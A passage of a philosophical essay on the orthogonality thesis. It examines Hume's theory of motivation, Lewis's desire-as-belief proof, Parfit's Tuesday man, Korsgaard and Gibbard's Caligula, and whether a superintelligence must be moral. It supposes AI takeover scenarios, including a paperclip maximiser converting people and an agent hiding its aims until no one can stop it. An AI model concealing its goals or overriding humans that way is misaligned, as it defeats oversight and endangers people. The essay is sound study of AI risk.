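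Smith argued that besires, states that are both beliefs and desires, are incoherent because one state cannot have both directions of fit. Holton thinks this argument wrongly assumes that both directions apply to the same content. Someone who judges that racism is wrong wants there to be less racism, not for racism to stop being wrong. A single state could therefore be both the belief that racism is wrong and the desire for less of it. Smith can still object that we don't need besires to explain what people do, but that objection appeals to simplicity and doesn't show that besires are impossible.

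The essay *Moral Motivation* makes a related point about beliefs. The belief that the airport train is about to leave doesn't settle whether to board, because you may want to reach the airport or avoid it, but the belief that going to the airport would be good does single out a course of action. The essay suggests that Hume's theory seems plausible because we usually test it on neutral beliefs like the one about the train. A Humean can coherently reply that a belief about a goal is still different from having the goal, but someone who thinks evaluative beliefs can motivate will want an argument for that.

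The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which minds are possible, so besires would threaten it only if every highly intelligent mind had to have them.

### Nagel's motivated desires

Thomas Nagel's objection, in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), is more relevant to the orthogonality thesis. Nagel agreed that a desire lies behind every intentional action, but he argued that some desires are "motivated", meaning that a person arrives at them through deliberation. Suppose you realise that a man is in pain because your heel is on his gouty toe, and you then want to move your foot. Nagel thought that the realisation could explain the desire without any earlier desire.

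Smith (1988), in *Reason and Desire*, replied that this misuses the word "motivate", because a motive has to contain a goal and a belief cannot. Smith compared this to ordinary inference. If I believe that it is raining and that rain makes the streets wet, I will conclude that the streets are wet. The first two beliefs explain the third, but they are not my motives for holding it. Beliefs might similarly explain a desire without motivating it.

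This defence preserves Hume's theory as stated but concedes most of what matters to Nagel. Smith explicitly leaves open whether certain beliefs produce certain desires in any fully rational person, just as premises produce conclusions. The overview in PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* describes rationalists who hold such a view. They think the belief that you are morally obliged to give $200 to Oxfam can directly create a desire to give it, which then leads to the donation, so every action still has a desire behind it. If machines worked like this, a sufficiently well-informed one might acquire moral aims just by learning moral truths.

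Philip Pettit replied to Smith in the same journal within the year, in *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987). He praised Smith for clarifying the debate but argued that Smith's paper missed the central issue and did not settle it in the Humeans' favour.

### Sinhababu's stronger theory

Sinhababu (2009), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, defends a theory with two principles. The first is that action requires a desire, and no mental states beyond a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. The second, which Smith's version lacked, is that reasoning can change a person's desires only if it starts from a desire. Sinhababu remarks that without this second principle, reason looks more like passion's master than its slave.

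The principle rules out Nagel's motivated desires, so Sinhababu has to explain cases in which people seem to reason their way to a new desire. Stephen Darwall had described one such case. Roberta grows up comfortably in a small town, only vaguely aware that people elsewhere are poor. At university she sees a film about textile workers in the American South, who suffer from lung disease, low pay and illegal attacks on their union. Shocked, she decides to spend a few hours a week handing out leaflets for a boycott. Darwall thought that her vivid awareness of the workers' situation was enough to move her, without any earlier desire to relieve suffering.

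Sinhababu takes Roberta's shock as evidence that she already wanted people not to suffer, since people feel displeasure when they discover that something they want is not the case. She had rarely thought about this desire because little in her life had brought it to mind. Similarly, most people strongly want their mothers to be safe, yet go for days without thinking about it if they have no cause for worry.

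To show how much depends on prior desires, Sinhababu introduces another viewer, Pinkerton, who dislikes working-class people and has a sadistic streak. He watches the same film and understands the workers' situation just as well, then looks for a summer job breaking unions. He resembles the villain needed to support the orthogonality thesis, since his knowledge gives him no sympathy for the workers. But Sinhababu uses him only against the idea that vivid imagination is enough to motivate. An opponent could say that Pinkerton doesn't believe something relevant, such as that the workers' suffering is a reason to help them. Anyone who finds that plausible will not take Pinkerton as evidence for Hume's theory.

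Duty seems to present another counterexample. A teacher who has promised to return papers tomorrow turns down a party to mark them, and says he is doing what he has to do, not what he wants to do. Sinhababu explains this by dividing desires into positive desires and aversions. We feel delight or disappointment about things we positively desire, and relief or anxiety about things we are averse to. The thought of facing the students empty-handed makes the teacher anxious, so he probably acts from an aversion to breaking his promise. We need aversions anyway to explain why a person surrounded by bees gets up and moves. Sinhababu argues more generally that a theory with only these familiar states is simpler than one that also gives moral beliefs a special power to motivate.

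The theory is therefore an inference to the best explanation, so critics can challenge both its fit with the evidence and its simplicity. May (2013), in *Because I Believe It's the Right Thing to Do*, argues that the theory rules out some ordinary explanations of action. We often say that someone did something because she believed it was right, and May sees no need to add an earlier desire to that explanation.

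A more basic problem with applying the theory to machines is that Sinhababu defends it only for human beings, while Bostrom cites the 2009 paper in support of a claim about all possible minds. In that paper, Sinhababu describes the theory as a truth about what humans do and are psychologically capable of doing, and adds in a footnote that it is probably not a necessary truth. Sinhababu even allows that nonhuman agents might make moral judgements that are beliefs and motivate by themselves. *Précis of Humean Nature* (Sinhababu 2018) again presents the theory as the best explanation of how human beings act, think and feel. The evidence also comes from humans, since it consists largely of feelings such as shock, anxiety and relief.

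### Lewis's proof

In *Desire as Belief* (1988), Lewis defended Hume against the view that a rational person desires things exactly as much as he or she believes they would be good. On that view, desire would follow automatically from belief. Lewis used decision theory to show that the view leads to a contradiction. Hájek and Pettit recount in *Desire Beyond Belief* (2004) that the 1988 proof was algebraic and rather complicated, and that Lewis published a simpler one in 1996. The simpler proof needs only a little probability theory.

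Let A be a statement such as "the town will build the bridge", and let A° be the statement that A would be good. P gives the person's probability for each statement. V(A) measures how much the person wants A to be true, on a scale from 0 to 1. The opponent's thesis is:

V(A) = P(A°)

On this thesis, someone who is 70% sure that the bridge would be good wants it to degree 0.7. The thesis has to hold for every possible assignment of degrees of belief, because Hume's opponent thinks that belief and desire are necessarily connected. So if the person learns something new, how much they want the bridge must still equal how sure they are that it would be good.

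If the person then learns that A is true, so the bridge will definitely go ahead, V(A) should stay the same. It measures how welcome the bridge would be, rather than a craving that ends once the bridge is there. In decision theory, V(A) is an average of the values of the ways A could come true, weighted by how likely each is if A is true. Learning A does not change those weights.

P(A°), however, becomes P(A°|A), the probability that the bridge would be good given that the town builds it. This is the standard Bayesian rule for learning from evidence. The thesis must hold both before and after, so V(A) equals P(A°) before and P(A°|A) afterwards. Since V(A) has not changed, it follows that:

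P(A°|A) = P(A°)

In other words, A and A° must be independent. Learning whether the town builds the bridge must not change how probable the person thinks it is that the bridge would be good. That is already surprising, because a town might be more likely to build good bridges than bad ones. But suppose the person regards them as independent and gives each a probability of 1/2. Each of the four possible combinations then has a probability of 1/4.

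Next, a reliable informant tells the person that at least one of the two statements is true ("A or A°"). This eliminates the combination in which both are false. The other three remain equally likely, so each now has a probability of 1/3.

| | Before | After learning "A or A°" |
|---|---|---|
| A is true and would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| A is true and would not be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| A is false but would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
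| A is false and would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |
| P(A°) | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| P(A°\|A) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

P(A°) has risen to 2/3, because A° is true in two of the three remaining combinations. P(A°|A) is still 1/2, because A° is true in one of the two combinations that include A. The thesis requires these numbers to be equal, so someone who satisfied it before now violates it just by learning something in the ordinary way. Lewis concluded that we should give up the thesis and keep the Bayesian rule.

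### Replies to Lewis

Most critics accept Lewis's arithmetic but question one of his assumptions. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, argued that neither Humeans nor their opponents need the desire-as-belief thesis, and that both should accept that a rational person desires a thing to the extent of its expected goodness. If the bridge, once built, is equally likely to do 10 units of good or 2, the person should want it to degree 6. These probabilities already assume that the town builds the bridge, so learning that it will do so doesn't change how much the person should want it, and Lewis's contradiction does not arise. Broome's formula doesn't settle the dispute over Hume, because it leaves open whether goodness itself depends on a person's desires.

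Alex Byrne and Alan Hájek, in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* (1997), proved a stronger version of Lewis's result and then looked for ways to avoid its conclusion. One is to adopt causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would bring about and ignores what it is merely evidence for. Another is to say that the proof applies only to extremely idealised agents. No human updates every probability perfectly, and a real machine might not either.

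Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, separated statements about what is the case from statements about what would be good. If a person treats the two kinds as independent and learns only facts of the first kind, the desire-as-belief thesis survives. The informant's message causes trouble because it mixes the two. But people do learn mixed statements, as when a friend tells you that either she turned the job down or taking it was a mistake.

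For cases like that, Bradley and List question the assumption that learning A leaves V(A) unchanged. They imagine someone poor at the 100 metres and good at the high jump, who would prefer a world in which high-jumping counts for more in judging athletes, but might prefer the opposite after learning that they will sprint well. If someone connects what is true with what would be good, learning the truth can reasonably change what they value. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), by Bradley and Orri Stefánsson, argues that Lewis's assumption is inconsistent with the standard form of the decision theory he was using. But they also refute, without that assumption, every version of the thesis on which there are only two levels of goodness, so at least part of Lewis's conclusion still holds.

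*Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'* (Campbell 2017) claims that Lewis's proof begs the question. Campbell argues that if the desire-as-belief thesis is true, P(A°) must always equal the probability that something good happens given A. A° would then already presuppose A, and we could not spread probability over the four combinations as Lewis did. Lewis could have answered with his argument from the 1970s that no statement's probability can always equal a conditional probability in this way. Campbell replies that this would be a different argument and that philosophers dispute it.

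Hájek and Pettit accept Lewis's proof but point out that it assumes A° is the same statement before and after the person learns something. If what counts as good or right depends partly on the person's state of mind, then A° can change as the person learns, and V and P can stay matched. Lewis thought this solution was too easy to be worth much, because nothing would then make A° a claim about what is objectively good.

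For the orthogonality thesis, it matters most which anti-Humean views escape. If goodness depends on what an agent already wants, a paperclip maximiser can regard paperclips as good, and the thesis is in no danger. If there is one objective good that every rational agent must want, the danger is obvious. Lewis considered such a view in 1996, under the name "desire by necessity":

V(A) = P(G|A)

Here G is the statement that something objectively good happens. A rational agent wants the bridge exactly to the extent that good is likely to come of it, and the same G applies to everyone. This formula already conditions on A, so Lewis's proof does not apply to it, though it expresses the opposing view that most threatens the orthogonality thesis. Campbell notes that Lewis described this view as comparatively simple and unproblematic and did not try to refute it. Campbell suspects that Lewis was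 too convinced a Humean to take it seriously.

### From Hume to orthogonality

Even if Smith is right that every action requires a desire, it doesn't follow that an intelligent agent could have any desire whatsoever. Intelligence might always come with certain desires, which would then explain the agent's actions just as Hume's theory requires.

Smith's 1988 paper describes two kinds of rationalist who agree with Hume that action needs a desire. A "belief-rationalist" thinks that some beliefs produce desires in any fully rational agent. A "desire-rationalist" thinks that beliefs can't do this, but that every fully rational agent has certain desires anyway. Smith's example is a desire to help satisfy everyone's desires.

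| | Does action need a desire? | Can beliefs alone produce a desire? | Does full rationality require particular desires? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hume | Yes | No | No |
| Belief-rationalist | Yes | Yes | Only given certain beliefs |
| Desire-rationalist | Yes | No | Yes |

To get from Hume's theory to orthogonality, one must also assume that learning and reasoning neither add nor remove final goals, and that high intelligence doesn't require any particular final goal. One must still show that a mind could start out with a goal as odd as making paperclips.

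Hume's own claims provide most of this support for the orthogonality thesis. He denied that reason can produce or oppose a passion, so reasoning alone could not make a paperclip maximiser care about morality. He also said that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's finger, which implies that a rational being need not prefer the world's survival to its own comfort. Hájek and Pettit also attribute to Hume the view that there are no necessary connections between beliefs and desires, even in a perfectly rational agent. On that view, the best-informed mind imaginable could have any desires without contradiction, which is close to the possibility claim. This would not answer Heylighen, who doubts that a single-minded maximiser could cope with its options, because a consistent combination of beliefs and desires can still be useless for planning.

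The modern arguments don't establish Hume's stronger claims. Smith's argument from direction of fit shows at most that action needs a desire, and Smith says it leaves both kinds of rationalism open. Sinhababu rules out belief-rationalism, but only for humans. The principle that reasoning must start from a desire doesn't rule out desire-rationalism either, since reasoning could start from a desire that every rational agent has.

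Smith even thinks that Hume's account of reason was too sparse. Someone might want to buy a Picasso and believe that the painting in front of him is one, yet have no desire to buy that painting. His beliefs may all be correct, so his failure must be one of practical reason. This correction is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, because an agent that reliably wants the means to its ends is just a good planner, whatever its ends are.

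Smith's later work gives another reason to doubt the inference. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), Smith, one of the three defenders whom Bostrom cites, still accepts Hume's theory of motivation but argues that all reflective agents are subject to moral requirements, however strange their desires. In a 1994 book, Smith had argued that desires are beyond criticism only if everyone who reasoned well enough would come to share them. Smith now calls that approach a dead end and tries to derive moral requirements from what it is to be an agent.

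But an agent can be subject to a requirement without meeting it. If Smith is right, a superintelligence that wanted only paperclips would be open to reasoned criticism, but it could still exist and be very good at making paperclips. Bostrom defined intelligence narrowly enough to allow for this. Smith's view would refute the possibility claim only if great skill at planning guaranteed that an agent met the requirements of reason.

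Orthogonality could still be true even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs do motivate. Bostrom described ways this could happen. For instance, a machine might never acquire those beliefs.

None of this supports the stronger versions of the thesis. On Hume's view, an agent's final goals depend on the desires it starts with, so a machine's goals would depend on how it acquires its first desires. Hume thought that nature gave human beings both benevolence and reason. A training process might likewise give a system certain desires while making it intelligent, without either causing the other. Capability and goals would then go together in practice, and Hume's account of motivation in the *Treatise* could still be right. These arguments also leave open whether engineers can build capable systems with a wide range of goals, since philosophers of motivation have not tried to say what any method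 of building minds would produce.

### How independent is this support?

This support comes from outside the AI risk community in both authorship and purpose. Hume published the *Treatise* more than two centuries before AI became a field. Smith and Lewis published their main arguments in the philosophy journal *Mind* in 1987, 1988 and 1996, well before Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis. Sinhababu's paper appeared in the *Philosophical Review* in 2009, when people were already writing about AI risk, but it concerns human psychology and does not discuss machines.

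These philosophers were mostly interested in ethics, and none of them stood to gain from making superintelligence look dangerous. Smith and Sinhababu wanted to know whether moral judgements can be beliefs if, as moral internalists hold, they also motivate people. Philosophers argued over Lewis's proof partly because some thought it threatened realism about value. Graham Oddie wrote that the proof, if sound, came as close to refuting such realism as any argument could, though he did not think it was sound.

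The support is also philosophical rather than experimental. Sinhababu appeals to familiar feelings and Lewis to the mathematics of probability. After nearly three centuries, philosophers still disagree about whether Hume was right. Bostrom's footnote lists three philosophers on Hume's side, but Nagel, Darwall and May, who were also outside the AI risk community, reached the opposite conclusion.

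## Coherent agents with strange aims

Hume held that a desire conflicts with reason only when it rests on a false belief. One way to test this is to imagine someone who reasons well and has no false beliefs but has a bizarre desire, and ask whether anything is wrong with him. Moral philosophers have invented several such people, whom Sharon Street calls "ideally coherent eccentrics". They resemble the paperclip maximiser, but the philosophers were arguing about where reasons come from, not about machines.

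### Parfit's Tuesday man

Parfit (1984) imagined a man with what he called Future-Tuesday-Indifference. The man cares equally about pleasure and pain on every future day except Tuesdays, which he doesn't care about at all. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much milder one the day after, even though he will mind the pain as much as anyone would when Tuesday arrives.

Parfit ruled out any mistake. The man knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt far more, that he is the one who will suffer, and that Tuesday is just part of a conventional calendar. He has no other belief that would justify his choice, such as that suffering on Tuesdays brings wisdom. Parfit concluded, "Preferring the worse of two pains, for no reason, is irrational."

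Parfit was arguing against theories that don't criticize people's ends. On the simplest, people have most reason to do whatever would best fulfil their present desires. A more demanding version appeals to the desires they would have if they knew the relevant facts and thought clearly. The Tuesday man already knows the facts and thinks clearly, so both theories imply that he should book the Tuesday operation. Parfit thought this was plainly wrong. He believed Hume had made a mistake in assuming that reasoning deals only with beliefs. Parfit held that there are also reasons for acting, and that a desire can be criticized if it doesn't provide one.

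Parfit argued that the example was not too bizarre to be useful by comparing it with cruder versions of familiar attitudes. Many people care less about pain the further away it is. Parfit imagined a man who cares equally about everything in the next 12 months and half as much about everything after that. He would choose three weeks of pain 13 months from now over two weeks of pain 11 months from now, because he counts the three weeks as only one and a half. Parfit's second man gives generously to flood victims who live within a mile of his home, but won't help those who live a mile and a quarter away. Both men draw an arbitrary line that makes no difference to how bad the suffering is.

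Parfit considered fewer desires irrational than one might expect. He called wanting parsley on the moon "an excellent whim", and wrote that having no concern for others, "though deplorable, may not be irrational". By that standard, a machine could ignore human welfare completely without being irrational, though its desire for paperclips might still be open to criticism.

Parfit also considered the reply that people who knew the facts and thought clearly would never have irrational desires. This reply resembles the hope that sufficiently intelligent machines will not have absurd goals. He said it was "hard to predict" whether the reply was true, and that a complete theory of rationality should condemn such desires anyway. So one of Hume's best-known critics left open the factual question that matters most for the orthogonality thesis.

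Parfit's argument also depends on the man being clear-headed. If he were confused about dates or bad at planning, Hume's followers could explain his choice as an ordinary error. To show that ends can be rational or irrational, Parfit had to describe someone who makes no mistakes about facts or means and still has an absurd end. The orthogonality thesis says that such agents are possible.

### Street's reply

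Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) argues that the man is not so obviously irrational once we imagine his life in detail. The philosopher Richard Chappell sets out and criticises her argument in a blog post, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). Street distinguishes two ways of filling in the story.

In one version, the man's preferences change at midnight, and he bitterly regrets the operation he booked. On Monday he tries to make sure that he will suffer on Tuesday, and on Tuesday he tries to escape what he arranged. It is almost as if a different person took over his body once a week, so the booking starts to look like a wrong done to someone else.

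In the other, he remains indifferent on Tuesdays themselves. Street called this character Indy and suggested that an odd evolutionary history might have made him this way. Every Tuesday Indy becomes detached from pain, like a Buddhist monk walking calmly over hot coals. He feels the pain but doesn't suffer from it in the ordinary way, so it seems sensible for him to schedule painful operations for Tuesdays.

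Chappell objects that Indy doesn't have the preference Parfit described. Indy wants to avoid suffering, and he happens to suffer less on Tuesdays. If he were locked in a dungeon with no calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding pain. Parfit's example needs someone who experiences pain the same way every day and cares about Tuesdays as such.

To separate the two, Chappell offers Indy a choice. A machine can make him suffer moderately on Wednesday, or intensely on Tuesday after brainwashing him into thinking it is Wednesday, so that his detachment doesn't protect him. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, Chappell thinks he is as irrational as Parfit said.

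This is a good objection to using Indy as a defence of Future-Tuesday-Indifference. But the second half of the dilemma relies on the intuition Street was questioning. Someone who thinks that what matters to a creature depends on what it values could say that an agent who chose Tuesday would be very strange but not mistaken. Chappell and Street disagree about whether to call such an agent irrational, but Chappell's version of the case assumes we can coherently describe one.

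### Parfit's later argument

Hume's followers can criticise the Tuesday man without admitting that any single desire is irrational. As Chappell (2021) points out in *Parfit's Ethics*, they can say that a person's desires should fit together, so someone who minds pain on other days should also mind it on Tuesdays. But the man could also meet this requirement by no longer caring about future agony on any day, which does not seem better.

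In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit ruled this out with the stronger claim that everyone has a reason to want to avoid all future agony, whatever they care about now. If reasons came only from present desires, someone who didn't care about tomorrow's agony would have no reason today to prevent it. He thought no acceptable theory could imply this.

David Sobel replied that people who base reasons on desires can also accept that if you will later have a reason to get something, you have a reason now to help bring it about. You will want the agony to stop when it comes, so you have a reason to prevent it today. Chappell answered that this might explain why you should act, but not why you should *want* to avoid agony. On Sobel's approach, a desire to be in agony or to count blades of grass could generate reasons just as a desire to avoid agony does.

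Chappell's answer is persuasive if one already thinks that some things are worth wanting. But even if Parfit was right, his conclusion is about the reasons people have, and he did not claim that everyone responds to them.

### Korsgaard's argument and Gibbard's Caligula

Christine Korsgaard, a follower of Kant, offered a different argument against the idea that any coherent set of aims is as good as another. Like Street, she thinks that value comes from valuing and does not exist independently of it. Walden describes a dispute between two camps that share this starting point. Kantians look for requirements in practical reason itself, which all agents have in common, while Humeans think that someone who really doesn't care about suffering may have no reason to relieve it. Korsgaard tried to show that anyone who values anything must value humanity. In outline, her argument runs:

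1. People can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives them a reason to act.
2. They cannot rationally pursue an end without regarding it as good, but most of their ends are simply things they happen to want, which have no value in themselves.
3. So they must think that their own rational choice makes these ends worth pursuing. In thinking this, they value their own humanity, meaning their capacity to choose ends rationally.
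4. Other people have this capacity too, so they must value humanity in everyone.

Korsgaard (2021), in *Valuing Our Humanity*, traces the argument to her 1986 paper and discusses two objections from readers. One is that something value depends on need not be valuable itself. Nobody could enjoy a concert without oxygen, but oxygen is not what makes the concert good. Korsgaard now answers that valuing people means treating what they choose or care about as worth pursuing. If you treat your own interests this way simply because they are yours, you already value yourself.

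The other objection is that a person could value only his own humanity. Allan Gibbard's ideally coherent Caligula, from *Morality as consistency in living* (1999), a response to Korsgaard's lectures on Kant, is the most extreme version of this objection. This Caligula, named after the Roman emperor notorious for cruelty, aims to make other people suffer as much as possible, and his beliefs and aims are perfectly consistent. If he is possible, then valuing something does not commit a person to valuing humanity in general. To answer the example, Korsgaard has to find a contradiction in Caligula's outlook.

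Korsgaard accepts that consistency alone is not enough. To be consistent, Caligula must admit that his victims' humanity gives *them* reasons, just as his own gives him reasons, but this would leave them permanently at odds. She therefore argues that reasons cannot be private, drawing on Wittgenstein's argument that there could not be a language that only one person could possibly understand. Someone who knows a language cannot hear its words as mere noise, so if a victim asks, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?", the tormentor must recognise that a person is speaking. He realises that in the victim's place he would think his tormentor had an obligation to stop. Korsgaard concludes that he is therefore obliged to stop.

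The weak point is the step from understanding someone's reasons to sharing them. Gibbard's Caligula could understand his victims perfectly, and would need to if he wanted to hurt them as much as possible. He could agree that they had every reason to want him to stop, and take their pleas as a sign that his plan was working. Chess players also follow their opponents' reasoning closely without wanting them to win.

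Even if Korsgaard is right, Caligula could ignore his obligation, just as a superintelligence could ignore the moral requirements that Smith describes. Korsgaard accepts that people often fail to do what they conclude they should.

### Why be an agent?

David Enoch's *Agency, shmagency* (2006) questions the strategy of deriving moral requirements from the nature of agency. Suppose nobody counts as playing chess unless they are trying to checkmate their opponent. Someone who moves the pieces without this aim is playing something else, which we could call "shmess", but that gives them no reason to switch to chess. Similarly, if agency requires an aim that a person lacks, the person can reply, "I am perfectly happy being a shmagent." Enoch concludes that the authority of reasons must come from somewhere other than the definition of agency.

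A common Kantian reply is that agency, unlike chess, is inescapable. Anyone who asks for a reason to be an agent is already deliberating about what to do, and so is an agent. Enoch's supporters can answer that being unable to leave a game does not give you a reason to try to win it. Other defenders of the Kantian strategy say that the requirements of agency can bind agents who have no further reason to be agents. Matthew Silverstein's *The Shmagency Question* (2015) argues that philosophers have considerably overestimated the force of Enoch's objection, because both sides have misunderstood where those requirements get their authority.

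The orthogonality thesis does not depend on who wins this argument. If an agent must by definition value humanity, then a paperclip maximiser is a shmagent rather than an agent, but it might be just as capable. Korsgaard's argument would threaten the thesis only if every highly capable planner had to be an agent in her demanding sense, and if such agents actually valued humanity rather than merely being committed to valuing it.

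Korsgaard's own account of animals suggests that the first condition may fail. She thinks that other animals pursue ends without asking whether their desires give them good reasons, and that only human beings can ask this. A machine might be like other animals in this respect and still plan much better than any human. But a capable planner has to check its own beliefs, and Korsgaard treats questioning a belief and questioning a desire as uses of the same reflective ability. If she is right, a very capable machine might also be able to question its goals, though it might not change them.

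### Does the irrationality affect planning?

Bostrom claims that the Tuesday man could still have "impeccable instrumental rationality," which may look like avoiding the problem through a convenient definition. We can test whether the separation between instrumental rationality and preferences is principled by asking whether the man's odd preference makes him worse at predicting or planning.

In Parfit's original version, it does cause trouble. Suppose that an operation on a Tuesday would cause 10 units of pain and one on a Wednesday would cause 1, and that the man is booked for this Wednesday. The table shows how he weighs his options as the week goes on.

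| Day of decision | Weight of a Tuesday operation | Weight of a Wednesday operation | What he prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 (tomorrow) | 1 (in two days) | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | 10 (today) | 1 (tomorrow) | Wednesday |
| Wednesday | 0 (next week) | 1 (today) | Next Tuesday |

If the clinic charges $5 for each change and he always acts on his current preference, he will soon be paying $10 a week for an operation that never happens. A better planner would foresee this, and might refuse to pay for changes he knew he would reverse or look for a clinic that didn't allow same-day cancellations. So he can be an excellent planner at every moment, as Bostrom says, but he doesn't have one stable goal, which makes him a poor model of a machine that single-mindedly pursues a strange aim.

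Chappell's version, in which the preference stays the same all week, is a better example. This man books the operation for Tuesday and keeps the appointment. He suffers more than he needs to, but he gets what he has wanted all week, and his odd preference never leads him to make a false prediction.

If he instead had a similar oddity in his beliefs, and thought that bridges could hold his weight on every day except Tuesday, he would make false predictions and take pointless detours, whatever his goals were. Failed predictions can correct arbitrary lines in beliefs, but not in final goals. This difference makes Bostrom's separation more than a choice of words, at least for goals that don't interfere with learning. A goal that does interfere, such as wanting to ignore all evidence on Tuesdays, would soon make a person worse at planning.

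### From imaginable to capable

These examples give the possibility claim some outside support, because none of the philosophers needed them for an argument that AI is dangerous. Parfit and Enoch thought that reasons exist independently of what anyone wants, and Street thinks that they don't, but all three took coherent eccentrics seriously. Parfit's book appeared in 1984, well before there was an AI risk community, and Gibbard and Enoch were arguing with Kantians about the foundations of morality.

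But their examples test only whether a set of beliefs and desires is consistent. Philosophers can make Caligula's outlook coherent by describing it that way, without explaining how he notices what is relevant, learns new skills or chooses among millions of possible plans. Heylighen doubts that a single-minded maximiser could do these things.

A real agent also needs a history that could have produced it. Evolution would tend to eliminate animals that took no precautions against injury on future Tuesdays, which is why Street had to suggest an unusual evolutionary past for Indy. Machines don't have to evolve in the wild, so this obstacle may not apply to AI, but some method would still have to give the machine both the skill and the strange aim.

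Strange aims can also put an agent in danger from other people. The historical Caligula ruled for less than four years before officers of his own guard killed him. Gibbard's more coherent version would presumably hide his aims until nobody could stop him. That would take considerable skill at predicting and deceiving people, and the example assumes he has it.

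## Superintelligences that would see or reconsider what is right

Gibbard's Caligula understands other people perfectly and wants them to suffer anyway. Some philosophers doubt that a superintelligence, a mind far better than ours in virtually every field, could be like him. It would presumably be better than us at ethics too, and it could examine its goals more carefully than any human has. Perhaps it would discover what is right and feel moved to do it, or notice that its goals were absurd and drop them. Or perhaps nothing could become that intelligent without learning to care about others.

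Bostrom accepted part of this long before he named the orthogonality thesis. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he wrote that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in the quality of its moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking. But he expected its motives to depend on its designers. The dispute is about whether better moral thinking would change a machine's motives.

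### Knowing what is right

Häggström defends the orthogonality thesis but has also given one of the clearest accounts of how it could be wrong. Häggström (2019), in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, tested Bostrom's theory of AI goals against four difficulties, including moral realism and the messiness of human motivation. He judged the criticisms "far from conclusive" but thought they called for some caution. In his 2021 reply to Müller and Cannon, Häggström combined three assumptions into what he called the "Moral Realism Tall Order":

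1. Some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks about them.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn which ones are true.
3. Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them is compelled to act on them.

If all three hold, a superintelligent paperclip maximiser would give up its goal, unless morality required maximising paperclips, which is unlikely.

On internet forums, people defend the second assumption by comparing morality with mathematics. They argue that a machine able to take over the world would know calculus, and would know that there are no married bachelors. It couldn't learn such things by observation, so it would have to reason its way to them. If there are moral truths, it should be able to reason its way to those too, and see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not. They add that being able to imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser doesn't refute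 this, because we can also imagine a brilliant reasoner who denies evolution, and nobody expects a superintelligence to do that.

The point about imagination is fair, but the comparison with mathematics is weaker. Someone who rejects a theorem will eventually contradict himself, and someone who rejects evolution will make bad predictions. No one has shown that Caligula must do either. If a false moral view can be coherent, a machine could remove every error and inconsistency from its thinking and still prefer paperclips. The forum argument therefore requires the machine to have some insight into what is worthwhile, beyond the ability to find mistakes.

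Even a machine with that insight might not care, so the third assumption is essential. It is a form of moral internalism, the view that whoever sincerely judges an act to be right is necessarily moved, at least somewhat, to do it. The philosopher Leonard Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, distinguishes two versions:

- **Strong internalism:** necessarily, anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something has a reason or a motive to do it.
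- **Conditional internalism:** necessarily, anyone who makes such a judgement has a reason or a motive to act on it if she also meets some further condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational.

Externalists deny both versions of internalism. The conditional version offers little reassurance about machines, since a superintelligence might not meet the condition, whether that is being psychologically normal or something else. Strong internalism guarantees only some motivation, which a stronger desire could outweigh, as Bostrom pointed out. Häggström's third assumption is stronger than either version, because it requires the machine to *act* morally.

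Dung uses the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers to report how many specialists accept the main parts of the combination that Häggström described. Among those who work on metaethics, the study of what morality is, 65.35% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, while 41.18% favoured internalism and 44.80% externalism. If realism and internalism were unrelated, about 27% of metaethicists would hold both (0.6535 × 0.4118). Dung warns that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the true figure is probably lower. Going by the totals alone, it could be as low as 6.5%. Many internalists also accept only a conditional version, so even fewer would accept the full combination.

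Dung grants strong internalism and argues that it still would not make a superintelligence behave well. He draws on the amoralist, whom philosophers usually present as a counterexample to internalism. An amoralist understands morality very well and is completely unmoved by it. She might be a professor of moral philosophy who writes excellent papers and gives sound advice, but feels no inclination to follow it.

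Strong internalists usually accept that such a professor could exist, and deny only that she sincerely judges anything to be right or wrong. R. M. Hare thought that such people use "ought" in an "inverted commas" sense, to report what others call obligatory. Other internalists say that amoralists are not fully competent with moral words. Neither explanation limits how intelligent the professor could be.

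Suppose a superintelligence announces that killing is wrong and immediately turns everyone into paperclips. Strong internalism is compatible with this and implies only that the machine's judgement was not a genuine moral one, which Dung calls "not comforting".

I think this reply succeeds against the argument from internalism. An opponent could still object that a superintelligence, by definition, outperforms us at virtually everything, so perhaps it must make genuine moral judgements too. But that would only change which machines we call superintelligent. A machine that lacked genuine moral judgement might still be just as good at predicting and planning, as Bostrom allows in a passage quoted in *the domain of orthogonality*. To rule out such a machine, an opponent needs the psychological claim that any sufficiently good planner will acquire the kind of moral understanding that motivates.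 Internalism does not supply that claim, because it concerns what such understanding involves and not who will have it.

If the Tall Order is true, even the possibility claim is false, since no sufficiently intelligent agent could keep an immoral goal. Häggström accepts this, and admits that it makes his answer to the biologist Lindenfors somewhat circular. Lindenfors had asked why a paperclip maximiser could not switch to a worthier aim. Häggström's answer assumed that a machine could have paperclips as a stable final goal, which the Tall Order denies.

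Armstrong pointed out to Häggström that there are also possibilities between the orthogonality thesis and the Tall Order. If a machine's final goal shifts as it reflects, the orthogonality thesis implies that it could settle on almost any goal, while the Tall Order implies that it could settle only on the one morality prescribes. But there might be a moderate number of goals it could settle on, some good for us and some terrible. The orthogonality thesis would then be false, but designers would still have to give the machine a starting goal that led to a good one.

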